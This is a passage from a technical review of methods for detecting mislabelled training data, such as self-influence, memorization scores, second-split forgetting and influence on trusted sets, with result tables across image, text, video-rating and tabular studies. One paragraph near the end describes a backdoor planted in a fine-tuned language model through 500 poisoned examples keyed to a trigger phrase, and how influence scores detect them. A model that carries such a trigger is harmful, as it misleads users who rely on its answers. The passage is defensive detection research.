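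Someone who has only the finished model can do none of this, but can still measure how its losses change when the parameters change slightly. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) did so for an image classifier trained to convergence on ImageNet with 1,000 mislabelled images. The variance of each image's loss over nearby parameter settings detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.958. The paper's explanation is that a memorised label depends on very precise parameter values, whereas features shared with other images support a correct one. The GEX score by Kim and colleagues relies on a similar effect.

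## Telling wrong labels from rare or difficult examples

Wrong labels get high self-influence scores because their errors are large, but some correct labels score high too. Self-influence multiplies an error factor by a measure of how unusual the input is, so a moderate error on a rare input can get the same score as a large error on a common one. The table shows two such examples in a two-class logistic regression, where unusualness is xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ.

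| Example | Probability of its label | Squared error | Unusualness | Self-influence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, common input | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 2.30 |
| Right label, rare input | 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.36 |

If the rare input were twice as unusual, the correct label would rank first. The loss differs enough between these two examples to separate them, but not when the model also predicts the rare example badly. Suppose the model gives the correct label "airplane" a probability of only 10% for the cockpit photograph. If the photograph is as unusual as the rare input in the table, it has the same loss as the wrongly labelled example and nine times the self-influence.

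### The memorization score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured self-influence by retraining networks instead of using a formula. Their memorization score for an example is

P(the model predicts its label, after training with it) − P(the model predicts its label, after training without it).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. An ordinary frog labelled "frog" scores close to 0, because the network can learn that label from other frogs. A frog labelled "cat" scores close to 1 if the network learns the label only when the example is in the training set. A wrong label that the network has fitted therefore keeps its high score, even though its loss and gradient shrink.

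Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, each with 70% of the 50,000 training images. About 2,800 of the networks were trained on any given image and about 1,200 were not, so the same networks can be used to score every image. Leaving out each image in turn would take millions of training runs.

The images with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. So the memorized images were more useful than average, even though some had wrong labels.

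To find the useful ones, Feldman and Zhang paired each training image that scored at least 0.25 with any test image of the same class whose chance of a correct prediction it raised by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs. Deleting the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%. A large drop was expected on these images because they were selected for their dependence on a training example, but it accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

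Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar images taken separately.

As a shortcut, the researchers also trained the network once on all the images and retrained only its last layer on each subset. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the memorized images close to others with the same label. Scores computed only from the last layer can miss memorized examples for the same reason, whether their labels are right or wrong.

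### Why one example is not enough to tell

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner may need to memorize examples that look useless. In this theory, each class consists of many subpopulations. The class "airplane" might include planes in flight, planes on runways and views from a cockpit. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail.

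Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has a single cockpit view. If about one in 50,000 future images is a cockpit view, learning this example's label will improve predictions on them. If only one in 50 million is, learning it has almost no benefit. The training set looks the same in both cases, so a learner can only be sure of getting the benefit by memorizing useless examples as well.

Feldman calculates how much a model's error rate rises if it doesn't fit rare examples, using a Zipf distribution in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error rate. With ten balanced classes, a model that guesses gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about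 7 percentage points. The best achievable error rate in this setting is about 15%.

The theory treats wrong labels differently depending on whether the data contains similar examples. If an ordinary frog has the label "cat", thousands of other frogs show the correct label, and memorizing the error can only do harm. If the only cockpit view has the wrong label, no other example reveals the error, and the learner should still memorize the label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Detectors also have nothing to compare such an input with.

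*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorization can also help models combine rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorization may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

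Measuring an example's influence on other data may show whether it is useful. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, notes that useful and useless examples both have high self-influence, but that a useful example also strongly affects the prediction for at least one test example. This check can miss useful examples because the test set may contain nothing similar to them. A subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 images has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so most useful examples this rare would look useless.

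### Small classes lose the most

Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorization to hurt under-represented groups the most, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from. Deleting highly memorized examples should have a similar effect.

Detectors can make this worse by flagging examples from small classes more often. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* with two crescent-shaped classes, one with 90% of the examples and the other with 10%. Each class contains five wrong labels. The model tends to be underconfident about the small class, so the ten examples with the least trusted labels all come from that class. In benchmark comparisons, detectors also remove too many examples from small classes in real data.

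### Self-influence in language tasks

*Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) tested self-influence on translation, question answering and toxic comment detection, using TracIn and the Arnoldi score with 30 directions.

They first checked whether the rankings were stable. The table compares pairs of models that differ as described in the first column. The overlap is the share of one ranking's top 10% that is also in the other's top 10%, which would be 10% by chance. The ranges cover different layers and, in the first two rows, both methods.

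| What changed | Data | Overlap of the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters, data order and batch size | Questions from Google users | 78–88% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Starting parameters, data order and batch size | Web translations | 41–65% | 0.73–0.90 |
| Model size, from 220 to 770 million parameters | Questions from Google users | 42–68% | 0.43–0.63 |
| Type of attention, with the same model size | Questions from Google users | 42–61% | 0.29–0.59 |

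The rankings were fairly stable across training runs of the same architecture but much less stable across architectures, so whether an example counts as an outlier depends partly on the model. Scores from the last layers were among the most stable across training runs on the questions, but the least stable across architectures.

A stable ranking can still place mislabelled examples low. The question dataset, Natural Questions, pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages, and experts had checked 205 randomly chosen examples. None of the examples they marked as mislabelled were in the top 20% by self-influence. The sample is small, but a random ranking would put about a fifth of them there. This may be because many queries have no answer in the passage, so thousands of correct "no answer" labels may support a wrong one.

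Bejan and colleagues also planted errors by changing the answers of 10% of the examples. With scores from the last layers, the top 20% of the ranking contained 29% of the planted errors and the top 30% contained 94%. Planted errors therefore made up only about 15% of the first fifth of the ranking, but 65% of the next tenth. The researchers suspect that other outliers already in the data fill the top of the ranking.

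They then tried two ways of using the scores. Filtering deletes the highest-scoring examples before training. Reweighting sorts the examples into bins by self-influence, and an algorithm chooses a bin for each training step based on how much the model has been learning from each one. No bin is permanently excluded, so the model can still learn from rare examples.

| Training data and test | Measure | All data | Filtering | Reweighting |
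|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web translations, tested on news | BLEU | 21.4 | 30.5 (90% deleted) | 31.4 |
| Natural Questions, tested on the same kind of data | F1 | 64.0 | 63.1 (10% deleted) | 64.3 |
| Natural Questions, tested on trivia questions | F1 | 20.6 | 23.5 (5% deleted) | not tested |
| Toxic comments, tested on the same kind of data | F1 | 67.4 | 67.2 (5% deleted) | 70.6 |

Filtering helped most when the test data came from a different source. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors as the training data, so a model that has learned those errors scores higher by repeating them. On TriviaQA, a carefully made set of trivia questions, deleting 2% of the examples lowered F1 from 80.2 to 79.7, and deleting 10% lowered it to 77.0.

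Reweighting did better than filtering on all three datasets where the table compares them, though the gain on Natural Questions was small. The result for toxic comments depended on the number of bins. F1 was 70.6 with ten bins and 67.6 with 25. Bins based on simpler signs of difficulty, such as passage length or rare words, did not produce the same gains on the question-answering data.

### A high AUROC can hide the confusion

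*Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) applies self-influence to a model that predicts human ratings of AI-generated videos. The ratings cover five dimensions, including visual quality and how well the video matches its text prompt. A rating can be wrong on one dimension and right on the others, so the paper computes a separate self-influence score for each dimension.

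Each score is a squared gradient norm for the last layer, so it combines the residual with the length of the video's feature vector. The features are the same for all five dimensions, so a video's scores can differ across dimensions only because of the residuals.

Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted 10% of the ratings for each dimension. Self-influence detected the corrupted ratings with an AUROC ranging from 0.956 for text alignment to 0.990 for visual quality. They warn that difficult examples with correct ratings may also score high, and that the test does not show that every high-scoring example is an error.

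AUROC falls only slightly when correct but difficult examples rank above the errors, provided those examples are rare. The dataset has about 36,900 videos, so corrupting 10% of the ratings creates about 3,690 errors and leaves 33,210 ratings unchanged. Suppose 2% of the unchanged ratings, about 660, are correct but difficult and rank above every error, while the rest rank below every error. The AUROC is 0.98, even though the first 660 videos on the list all have correct ratings.

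The effect of deletion depended on how many examples the researchers removed. They tried between 0.1% and 2% of the examples per dimension. Performance peaked at 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the dimension, and fell below that of the original model when they deleted too many. With the best amounts, deletion raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.683 to 0.696. Giving high-scoring ratings less weight instead of deleting them raised it to 0.694.

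### Second-split forgetting

Early training can reveal wrong labels, but networks also learn rare and difficult examples late. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, look at how quickly a network forgets an example after learning it:

1. Split the training set into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it predicts every label in A, including the wrong ones.
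3. Continue training on B alone.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the network no longer predicts its label.

The network quickly forgets a frog in A labelled "cat" because B contains many frogs labelled "frog", but it forgets a cockpit view labelled "airplane" slowly because little in B contradicts that label. It tends to remember examples that are difficult but not rare, because similar examples in B reinforce their labels. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this pattern for linear models with more parameters than examples, assuming that the subpopulations have unrelated features. If training on B continues indefinitely, the network forgets the rare examples too.

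To test the method on rare examples, the researchers merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups, with between 32 and 500 images from each original class. The size of an image's original class strongly affected how late the network learned the image, but hardly affected how soon the network forgot it.

The next table gives the AUROC for finding 10% random label noise.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
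|---|---|---|
| Learning time (epoch after which the prediction stays right) | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs with the right prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

A network forgets an image when it stops predicting the image's recorded label. Forgetting time alone is not always the best detector, but its false alarms do less harm. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, deleting the images that the network forgot first hurt accuracy less than deleting random images, and deleting the images it learned last hurt more. With added noise, deleting the images forgotten first improved accuracy.

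The method can miss wrong labels when annotators make the same mistake throughout the dataset, because B then reinforces the wrong labels in A. It can also miss a wrong label on an isolated input. Nothing in B contradicts that label, so the model should forget it as slowly as a correct one.

Quickly forgotten examples can also be correctly labelled and useful. In a network that distinguished horses from airplanes, the first examples forgotten included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. These images show that the background does not determine the class, which the network needed to learn. Forgetting also depends on the learning rate, and the network may forget nothing if the rate is too low or everything if it is too high.

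### Adding an outlier score

Self-influence loses information by multiplying its two factors, so a simple remedy is to report them separately. In the opening example, the wrong label has a squared error of 0.81 and the correct one 0.09, which distinguishes the two despite their equal self-influence. Separate reporting does not help with the cockpit view that the model predicts badly, because both of its factors are high.

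Combining the factors differently can favour either kind of example. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, score each recorded label by dividing its predicted probability by the entropy of all the predicted probabilities. The entropy is scaled to a maximum of 1 and is high when the model is undecided. A low score marks a suspicious label.

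Suppose a ten-class model gives one image a probability of 5% for its label and 95% for another class. The entropy is 0.086 and the score is 0.58. A second image gets 10% for every class, so its entropy is 1 and its score is 0.1. The second image is inspected first because its score is lower, even though the model gives its label a higher probability.

This suits the score's purpose, which is to find images that belong to none of the classes, but it also ranks unusual images with correct labels higher. With held-out predictions from the same model, the score had a slightly higher AUROC than the label's probability alone on food photographs from the web (0.923 against 0.922) and a slightly lower one on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels (0.987 against 0.991).

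Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, multiplied a difficulty score by the image's distance from the centre of its cluster and added a fourth group to their detector, hoping to isolate difficult images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the average number of false alarms fell from 7,389 to 2,289 because the new version removed fewer images. The advantage vanished when both versions removed the same number, and the original detector had only 2,054 false alarms when it used four groups.

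Their results also suggest that the confusion matters most when few labels are corrupted. They counted a correct label as difficult if it was among the hardest 20% in its recorded class. Such labels made up 53% of the false alarms at 5% corruption and 74% at 10%, but only 0.1% at 40%. Part of this drop comes from the definition, because at 40% corruption the corrupted images can fill most of the hardest 20% of each class. The share also depends on the cut-off, and at 5% corruption it ranges from 18% for the hardest 10% to 81% for the hardest 30%.

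### Ranking within each class

Comparing each example only with others that have the same label can protect small classes. Chen and colleagues subtract the class's median difficulty from each score and divide the result by a measure of the spread within the class. Kuan and Mueller adjust the predicted probabilities by each class's average. Their adjustment did not reliably improve detection, and on the food photographs it lowered the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.900. They still consider it useful when giving errors in every class equal attention matters more than finding as many errors as possible.

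Chibane and colleagues calibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities on separate data until they match how often it is right. After calibration, the ten most suspicious labels in the example with two crescents came from both classes.

None of these adjustments fully protects rare groups within a class. If a dataset has 5,000 airplanes and one cockpit view, ranking examples within the "airplane" class may still put the cockpit view first.

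### Inspecting and deleting

Many of these mistakes do little harm when a person inspects the ranked examples. A reviewer who sees the cockpit view can use knowledge that isn't in the training set to confirm the label in seconds and keep the image, whereas automatic deletion could remove it unchecked.

In one test in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), all 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images wrong. Other researchers had relabelled the validation set, and their results were clear for 1,833 of these images. Of those, 61% had wrong original labels, compared with 11.1% of all the validation images. Reviewing them would therefore find more than five times as many errors per image as reviewing random images, but deleting all 1,833 would remove about 710 correct labels along with about 1,120 wrong ones.

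The opposing view is that missing an error does more harm than losing a correct example. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that this is often true in large datasets with many redundant examples, because the model can memorize the errors that remain. The argument works for common examples, but rare ones are by definition not redundant. The argument is also stronger when there are many errors, and Li and colleagues gained most from deleting examples at 60% symmetric noise.

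In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), deleting flagged apps never raised the model's AUROC above its original 0.793. Three detectors agreed in flagging only 7,598 of 870,514 apps, less than 1%. According to the paper, correcting so few labels could hardly change the overall result, and deleting flagged apps also removed useful information. The test labels contained the same kinds of error, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

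Correcting labels instead of deleting examples avoids losing information. Wang and colleagues rechecked the 1% of text-alignment ratings with the highest self-influence, about 370 videos, and found that many were too low. One video largely matched its prompt, a knight riding through fog, but had the lowest possible rating. Retraining on the corrected ratings raised the rank correlation for text alignment from 0.506 to 0.516, about as much as deletion did.

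Reviewers' time still limits how many examples they can inspect. Kuan and Mueller point out that an analyst would struggle to check even 1% of a dataset with millions of examples. If rare but correct examples fill the top of the list, as other outliers may have done in Natural Questions, the reviewer could run out of time before reaching most of the errors.

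## How detection compares across methods and kinds of noise

Researchers have tested self-influence on emails, photographs, questions and video ratings, with many kinds of errors. The table gives one result from each main study, and results without a percentage sign are AUROCs. The last three studies use a related score, the effect of a training example on other examples whose labels are reliable. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) applies it to tabular data, *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) to handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) to CIFAR-10.

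| Study | Data and model | Wrong labels | Did the model learn them? | Score | Result | Plain loss, where compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang (2017) | Emails, logistic regression | 10%, random | Unclear | Self-influence | Better than loss (curves only) | Worse |
| Garima and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 10%, plausible confusions | Yes, at least 96% | TracIn, nine checkpoints | Over 80% in the top 20% | – |
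| Schioppa and colleagues (2022) | A tenth of MNIST, small network | 20%, random | Unclear | LiSSA | 0.989 | – |
| Kim and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10%, random | Unclear | Arnoldi | 0.62 | – |
| Bejan and colleagues (2023) | Natural Questions, language model | 10%, changed answers | Unclear | Self-influence, last layers | 94% in the top 30% | – |
| *Learning to Weight Parameters* (2025) | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 10%, planted | Unclear | Gradient norm, learned weights | 0.836 | – |
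| Li, Li and Chen (2025) | CIFAR-10, last layer of ResNet-18 | 10%, planted | Unlikely | Gradient leverage | 0.970 | – |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Video ratings, last layer | 10%, random | Unclear | Gradient norm | 0.956 to 0.990 | – |
| Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) | 22 image settings, two pretrained networks | 5% to 60%, human, web and symmetric | Yes, nearly all the human errors | Self-influence, final model | 0.827 | 0.838 |
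| Brophy and colleagues | 22 tabular datasets, boosted trees | 40%, random | Unclear | Influence on validation examples | Slightly better rank than loss | Similar |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | MNIST fours and nines, small network | 20% of the nines | Unclear | Influence on misclassified test images | Almost 90%, with 0.4% of right labels flagged | – |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 20%, symmetric | Unclear | Influence on a trusted set | 0.759 | – |

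### Why the table is not a ranking

The data alone can change an AUROC by more than the choice of score does, so the table does not show which score is best. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues added 5% random label errors to three image collections and ran confident learning on each, using features from the same pretrained network. The AUROC was 0.967 on X-rays of body parts, 0.862 on general photographs (STL-10), and 0.679 on dermatology images.

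Detection also depends on how the model is trained. Two studies used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, and one reached an AUROC of 0.970 while the other reached 0.62. The first trained only the last layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

A score on one measure can't be converted into a score on another. On STL-10, the data-cleaning tool FastDup had a slightly higher AUROC than confident learning (0.875 against 0.862) but about half the average precision (0.205 against 0.416). Top-fraction recall also depends on the noise rate, because the top 20% of a ranking can contain every error when 10% of the labels are wrong, but at most half of them when 40% are wrong.

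Comparisons within one study are more informative, but only three rows include a comparison with plain loss. Self-influence did better than loss on the emails and slightly worse on the images. For the boosted trees, self-influence and influence on validation examples performed almost equally well.

Gröger and colleagues also provide a comparison of this kind. Their own detector measures an image's distance m₌ to the nearest image with the same label and its distance m≠ to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

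m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²),

and a low value marks a suspicious label. If the nearest image with the same label is at distance 0.4 and the nearest with another label is at 0.1, the score is 0.06. An unusual image that is 0.4 away from both gets 0.5, so being far from everything does not make its label suspicious. Self-influence, by contrast, rises with how unusual the input is. With the same pretrained features as confident learning, this detector reached 0.977 on STL-10 and 0.985 on the X-rays. On the dermatology images it did no better than confident learning (0.678), which suggests that those features did not separate the classes well.

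### Random noise and noise from labelling rules

The broadest comparison under shared conditions is the 2024 benchmark by George and colleagues. It covers 19 text and tabular datasets, ranging in size from about 1,900 texts in Yoruba to 200,000 examples from Amazon. All the detectors used the same features and the same two kinds of model: a linear model on transformed inputs and boosted decision trees. George and colleagues trained about three million models.

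The researchers gave each dataset two sets of noisy labels. For the random noise, they picked each example with probability 30% and assigned it a random class. For the realistic noise, they used labels from hand-written rules. A spam rule, for example, might mark every message that contains a web link. When several rules applied to an example, they used the majority label, and they left out examples that no rule covered. The resulting error rates ranged from 3% to 50%.

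The benchmark includes self-influence, representer values and TracIn, alongside the loss, AUM, confident learning and four other detectors. AGRA, one of those four, compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch of other examples, and treats a low cosine similarity as a sign of a wrong label. The researchers applied methods designed for neural networks to boosted trees by treating the model after each new tree as a checkpoint.

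In one test, George and colleagues corrected the 10% of labels that each detector rated least trustworthy, then retrained the model. On most datasets, this lowered the test loss more than correcting a random 10% did. AGRA was the most consistent detector. They also single out AUM and the variance of gradients as promising, but not self-influence, representer values or TracIn. However, the detectors' results overlap so much across datasets that no method is clearly best, and George and colleagues did not tune each method exhaustively.

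Deleting suspicious examples worked less well under rule-based noise than under random noise, and a detector's performance on one kind did not clearly correlate with its performance on the other. Rules make the same mistake on many similar examples, such as every message with a link, so the wrong labels make one another look correct.

The two kinds of noise also had different error rates. Fifteen of the datasets have two classes, so a randomly chosen class is correct half the time, and the "30%" noise makes only about 15% of the labels wrong. On the same datasets, the rules were wrong about 21% of the time on average. The larger number of errors could explain some of the extra difficulty, and the uneven rates could also have weakened the correlation.

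Kuan and Mueller show how differently a detector can behave on natural and synthetic errors. They compared two detection scores, the probability of the recorded label and the entropy of the predictions, which ignores that label. The table gives the lift at 100, which is how many times more common errors are among the 100 most suspicious images than in the whole dataset. Random selection has a lift of 1.

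| Score, from held-out predictions | Food photographs, web labels | CIFAR-10N, fewer errors | CIFAR-10N, most errors | CIFAR-10, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded label | 4.99 | 11.10 | 2.49 | 5.01 |
| Entropy | 5.37 | 5.77 | 1.84 | 0.10 |

Entropy found slightly more errors at the top of the food ranking than the label's probability did, and it was well above chance on both sets of human labels. On the synthetic errors it did ten times worse than random selection. Natural errors tend to fall on images that are hard to classify or belong to no class, so a score that doesn't use the label can find many of them. Someone who tested entropy only on synthetic errors would reject it for every use. A test on natural errors can instead make a score look too good, because the score can do well by finding difficult images even if it doesn't measure whether their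 labels are right.

The lift of 0.10 also implies that the synthetic errors were less common on the images that were hardest for the model. If every label had been equally likely to be wrong, selection by entropy should have matched random selection.

Both studies found that better classifiers make better detectors. The detectors in George and colleagues' benchmark had higher AUROCs on datasets where the underlying model classified well, and Kuan and Mueller got their best single-model results with their most accurate network. Combining the scores of five networks worked even better, provided the more accurate networks had more weight.

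### From a ranking to a better model

A high AUROC does not guarantee a better model after cleaning. George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between a detector's AUROC and the test loss of a model trained on the examples the detector kept. Two detectors can make the same number of mistakes on different examples, and removing a correctly labelled example matters more where similar examples are scarce.

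In most cases the detectors removed a larger share of the smaller class, which left the classes even less balanced. Removing the same fraction of every class instead made little difference to the final model for most datasets. For the others, it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Automatic deletion also needs a cut-off, and choosing a good one required correctly labelled validation data. The researchers tried removing between 0% and 90% of the examples and kept the option that worked best on a validation set. Filtering usually improved the model when the validation labels were correct. When they were as noisy as the training labels, a model could score better by repeating the errors. In that case, the best-scoring option was usually to delete nothing, and filtering gave no improvement.

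George and colleagues see the need for correct labels to choose a cut-off as a basic flaw in filtering. A team with enough of these labels could train on them directly, or use them to decide how much weight to give the other examples. The objection is weaker when people inspect the ranking by hand, since they can stop once they find too few errors to justify the effort.

The examples at the top of such a list depend on the data. George and colleagues trained a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network and looked at the image that TracIn ranked as least trustworthy in each class. In CIFAR-10, these images included a windsurfer labelled "ship", a dog that looks like a cat and a close-up of the front of a truck. In Animal-10N, a collection of images of easily confused animals such as wolves and coyotes, they included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf and a photograph of a coyote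 sitting in a bus. Most of these images are unusual rather than clearly mislabelled.

### Influence on a trusted set

A small trusted set makes it possible to ask a different question: does giving a training example more weight make the model worse on examples whose labels are known to be right? If ḡ is the average loss gradient over the trusted set, the trusted loss changes at the rate

−ḡᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

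as the weight of training example i grows. A positive value marks a harmful example. The calculation needs only one inverse product, H⁻¹ḡ, instead of one per training example.

The earlier model of near-identical images shows what the trusted set adds. Suppose N training images share one feature that no other training image has, and the trusted set contains one correctly labelled image with that feature.

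| Training group | Self-influence of a wrong label | Self-influence of a right label | Effect of a wrong label on the trusted loss | Effect of a right label on the trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images, 10 wrong | 0.09 | 0.0011 | +0.01 | −0.0011 |
| 100 images, 60 wrong | 0.0067 | 0.015 | +0.01 | −0.015 |
| 3 images, 1 wrong | 0.67 | 0.17 | +0.33 | −0.17 |

When 60 of the 100 labels are wrong, self-influence ranks the right labels as the most suspicious, but the sign of each label's effect on the trusted loss still separates right labels from wrong ones. In this model, the effect of each wrong label is 1/N, however many other wrong labels agree with it. A rare image with a right label lowers the trusted loss, so it does not look suspicious.

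The advantage disappears when the trusted set has no similar image, because both kinds of label then have no effect in this model. A rare image such as the cockpit view would therefore usually go unchecked.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the approach by training a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% symmetric noise. Another 5,000 images, 500 from each class, formed the trusted set. They compared TracIn and LiSSA with GradSim, which multiplies the final model's gradients. They measured influence on the trusted loss, on the model's output for the right class, and on the margin between that output and the highest output for any other class. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the precision in the top 10%.

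| Method | Trusted loss | Output for the right class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.653, 51% | 0.598, 39% | 0.638, 51% |
| TracIn | 0.501, 54% | 0.716, 83% | 0.604, 70% |
| LiSSA | 0.759, 65% | 0.642, 49% | 0.742, 78% |

The best choice depends on the method and on how many images someone can inspect. LiSSA with the trusted loss has the highest AUROC, but TracIn with the output for the correct class finds more errors in the top 10%. With the trusted loss, 54% of TracIn's top 10% are errors, yet its AUROC is no better than chance, so the remaining errors must rank mostly below the correctly labelled images.

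TracIn may have performed poorly because the loss gradient gives little weight to trusted images that the model already classifies confidently, so a few difficult images can dominate the average. Using the output for the right class does not shrink the contributions of the confidently classified images in this way. This does not explain why LiSSA had a higher AUROC with the loss.

Scores that compared images without using the training labels had AUROCs of 0.532 and 0.475, as expected under symmetric noise from the proof about label-free scores. In a separate comparison, multiplying the first score by the training example's error signal raised its AUROC from 0.529 to 0.628. The features stayed the same, so the improvement came from adding the label.

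Average precision rose with the noise rate, but it also rose for a random ranking, so the increase does not mean detection improved. Between 5% and 40% noise, TracIn with the output for the right class rose from 0.329 to 0.800, while a random ranking rose from 0.050 to 0.395. TracIn's advantage shrank from more than six times the random value to about twice.

Results also varied by network. LiSSA's average precision with the trusted loss was 0.535 on the ResNet-18 but only 0.237 on MobileNetV2, close to the 0.198 of a random ranking. TracIn's best version stayed between 0.602 and 0.801 on all four networks. The ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs and the other three networks for 100. The longer training may have led those three to learn more of the wrong labels, which would hurt a score computed from the final model more than one that uses checkpoints.

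Removing the top 10% of images in TracIn's best ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7. Removing a random 1% lowered it by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did, so accuracy must vary a lot between training runs, and smaller differences in this test mean little.

Li, Zhao and colleagues do not report results for self-influence or plain training loss on CIFAR-10, so their experiment does not show whether 5,000 verified labels improve detection over scores that need no verified labels. It also does not show whether adding the 5,000 verified images to the training data would have helped more.

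### Digits, X-rays and a language model

Jørgensen and colleagues averaged each training example's influence over the test images that the model had misclassified, which also requires correct test labels. They were studying labelling bias, where one group has more wrong labels than another, so they relabelled 20% of the nines in MNIST as fours and left the labels of the fours unchanged.

With the Hessian reduced to its diagonal, one cut-off flagged almost 90% of the relabelled nines and 0.4% of the correctly labelled images. This amounts to roughly 1,070 errors and 40 false alarms, a precision of about 96%. The task was favourable, however, because all the errors pushed the model towards calling nines fours, and the score is designed to find examples that cause the model's mistakes. The study does not compare the result with ranking by loss.

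The separation was weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative, trained a ResNet-18, and computed the scores using only the last layer's Hessian. Wrong labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. The researchers consider this meaningful because only 20% of the labels were wrong, but at that rate a random ten would include three or more errors about a third of the time. Since they changed only positive labels, the overall error rate was probably nearer 10%, which would lower that chance to about 7%, but a single X-ray is weak evidence at either rate. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artefacts, so unusual inputs may again have contributed to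 the weak separation.

Measuring influence on chosen examples can also find errors that support one another. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The gradient norm, the simplest form of self-influence, found these 500 with an AUROC of only 0.570. This fits the argument about support, because each poisoned example makes the others easier to learn. TracIn reached 0.966 when it measured influence on the wrong answer to questions containing the trigger. Removing the 500 examples TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%.

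That search requires knowing the trigger and the behaviour it causes. When the reference questions left out the trigger or used the correct answer, TracIn's average precision fell from 0.872 to 0.309 or less. A simpler test showed the same dependence, using some training examples with wrong answers and others with explanations copied from a different question. Measuring influence on the answer found the wrong answers, but measuring it on the explanation hardly found them.

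### Boosted trees and the loss baseline

Gradient-boosted decision trees are among the most accurate models for tabular data. The model is the sum of many trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. Each tree sorts the examples into groups, called leaves, by their input values, and then adds the same correction to every prediction in a leaf.

Brophy and colleagues adapted TracIn to these models under the name BoostIn. It treats each tree as a training step and counts an effect of one example on another only when both fall in the same leaf. An example always shares a leaf with itself. With squared loss and no penalty, its self-influence under BoostIn is therefore

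Σₜ η rₜ² / Nₜ,

where rₜ is its residual after tree t, Nₜ is the number of examples in its leaf and η is the learning rate. When a model fits a single constant to N responses, each response has a leverage of 1/N. Each tree thus contributes leverage times the squared residual, as in linear regression. An example that the trees keep placing in small leaves counts as unusual.

For their main detection test, however, the researchers measured influence on other examples. They corrupted 40% of the training labels in 22 datasets and trained four popular implementations of boosted trees. They then added up each training example's influence on a random tenth of the test examples, whose labels were still correct. They inspected between 5% and 30% of the training data, starting with the most harmful examples, and counted the wrong labels. For comparison, they also inspected the examples with the highest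 training loss.

BoostIn and LeafInfSP, a simplified influence function for trees, had slightly better average ranks than the loss, but all three improved on random inspection by about the same amount. Using a small set of correct labels therefore improved detection little here. The researchers did test self-influence in a follow-up, where they corrected the errors they had found and retrained the models, but it was not among the methods they name as best by test loss, AUC or accuracy.

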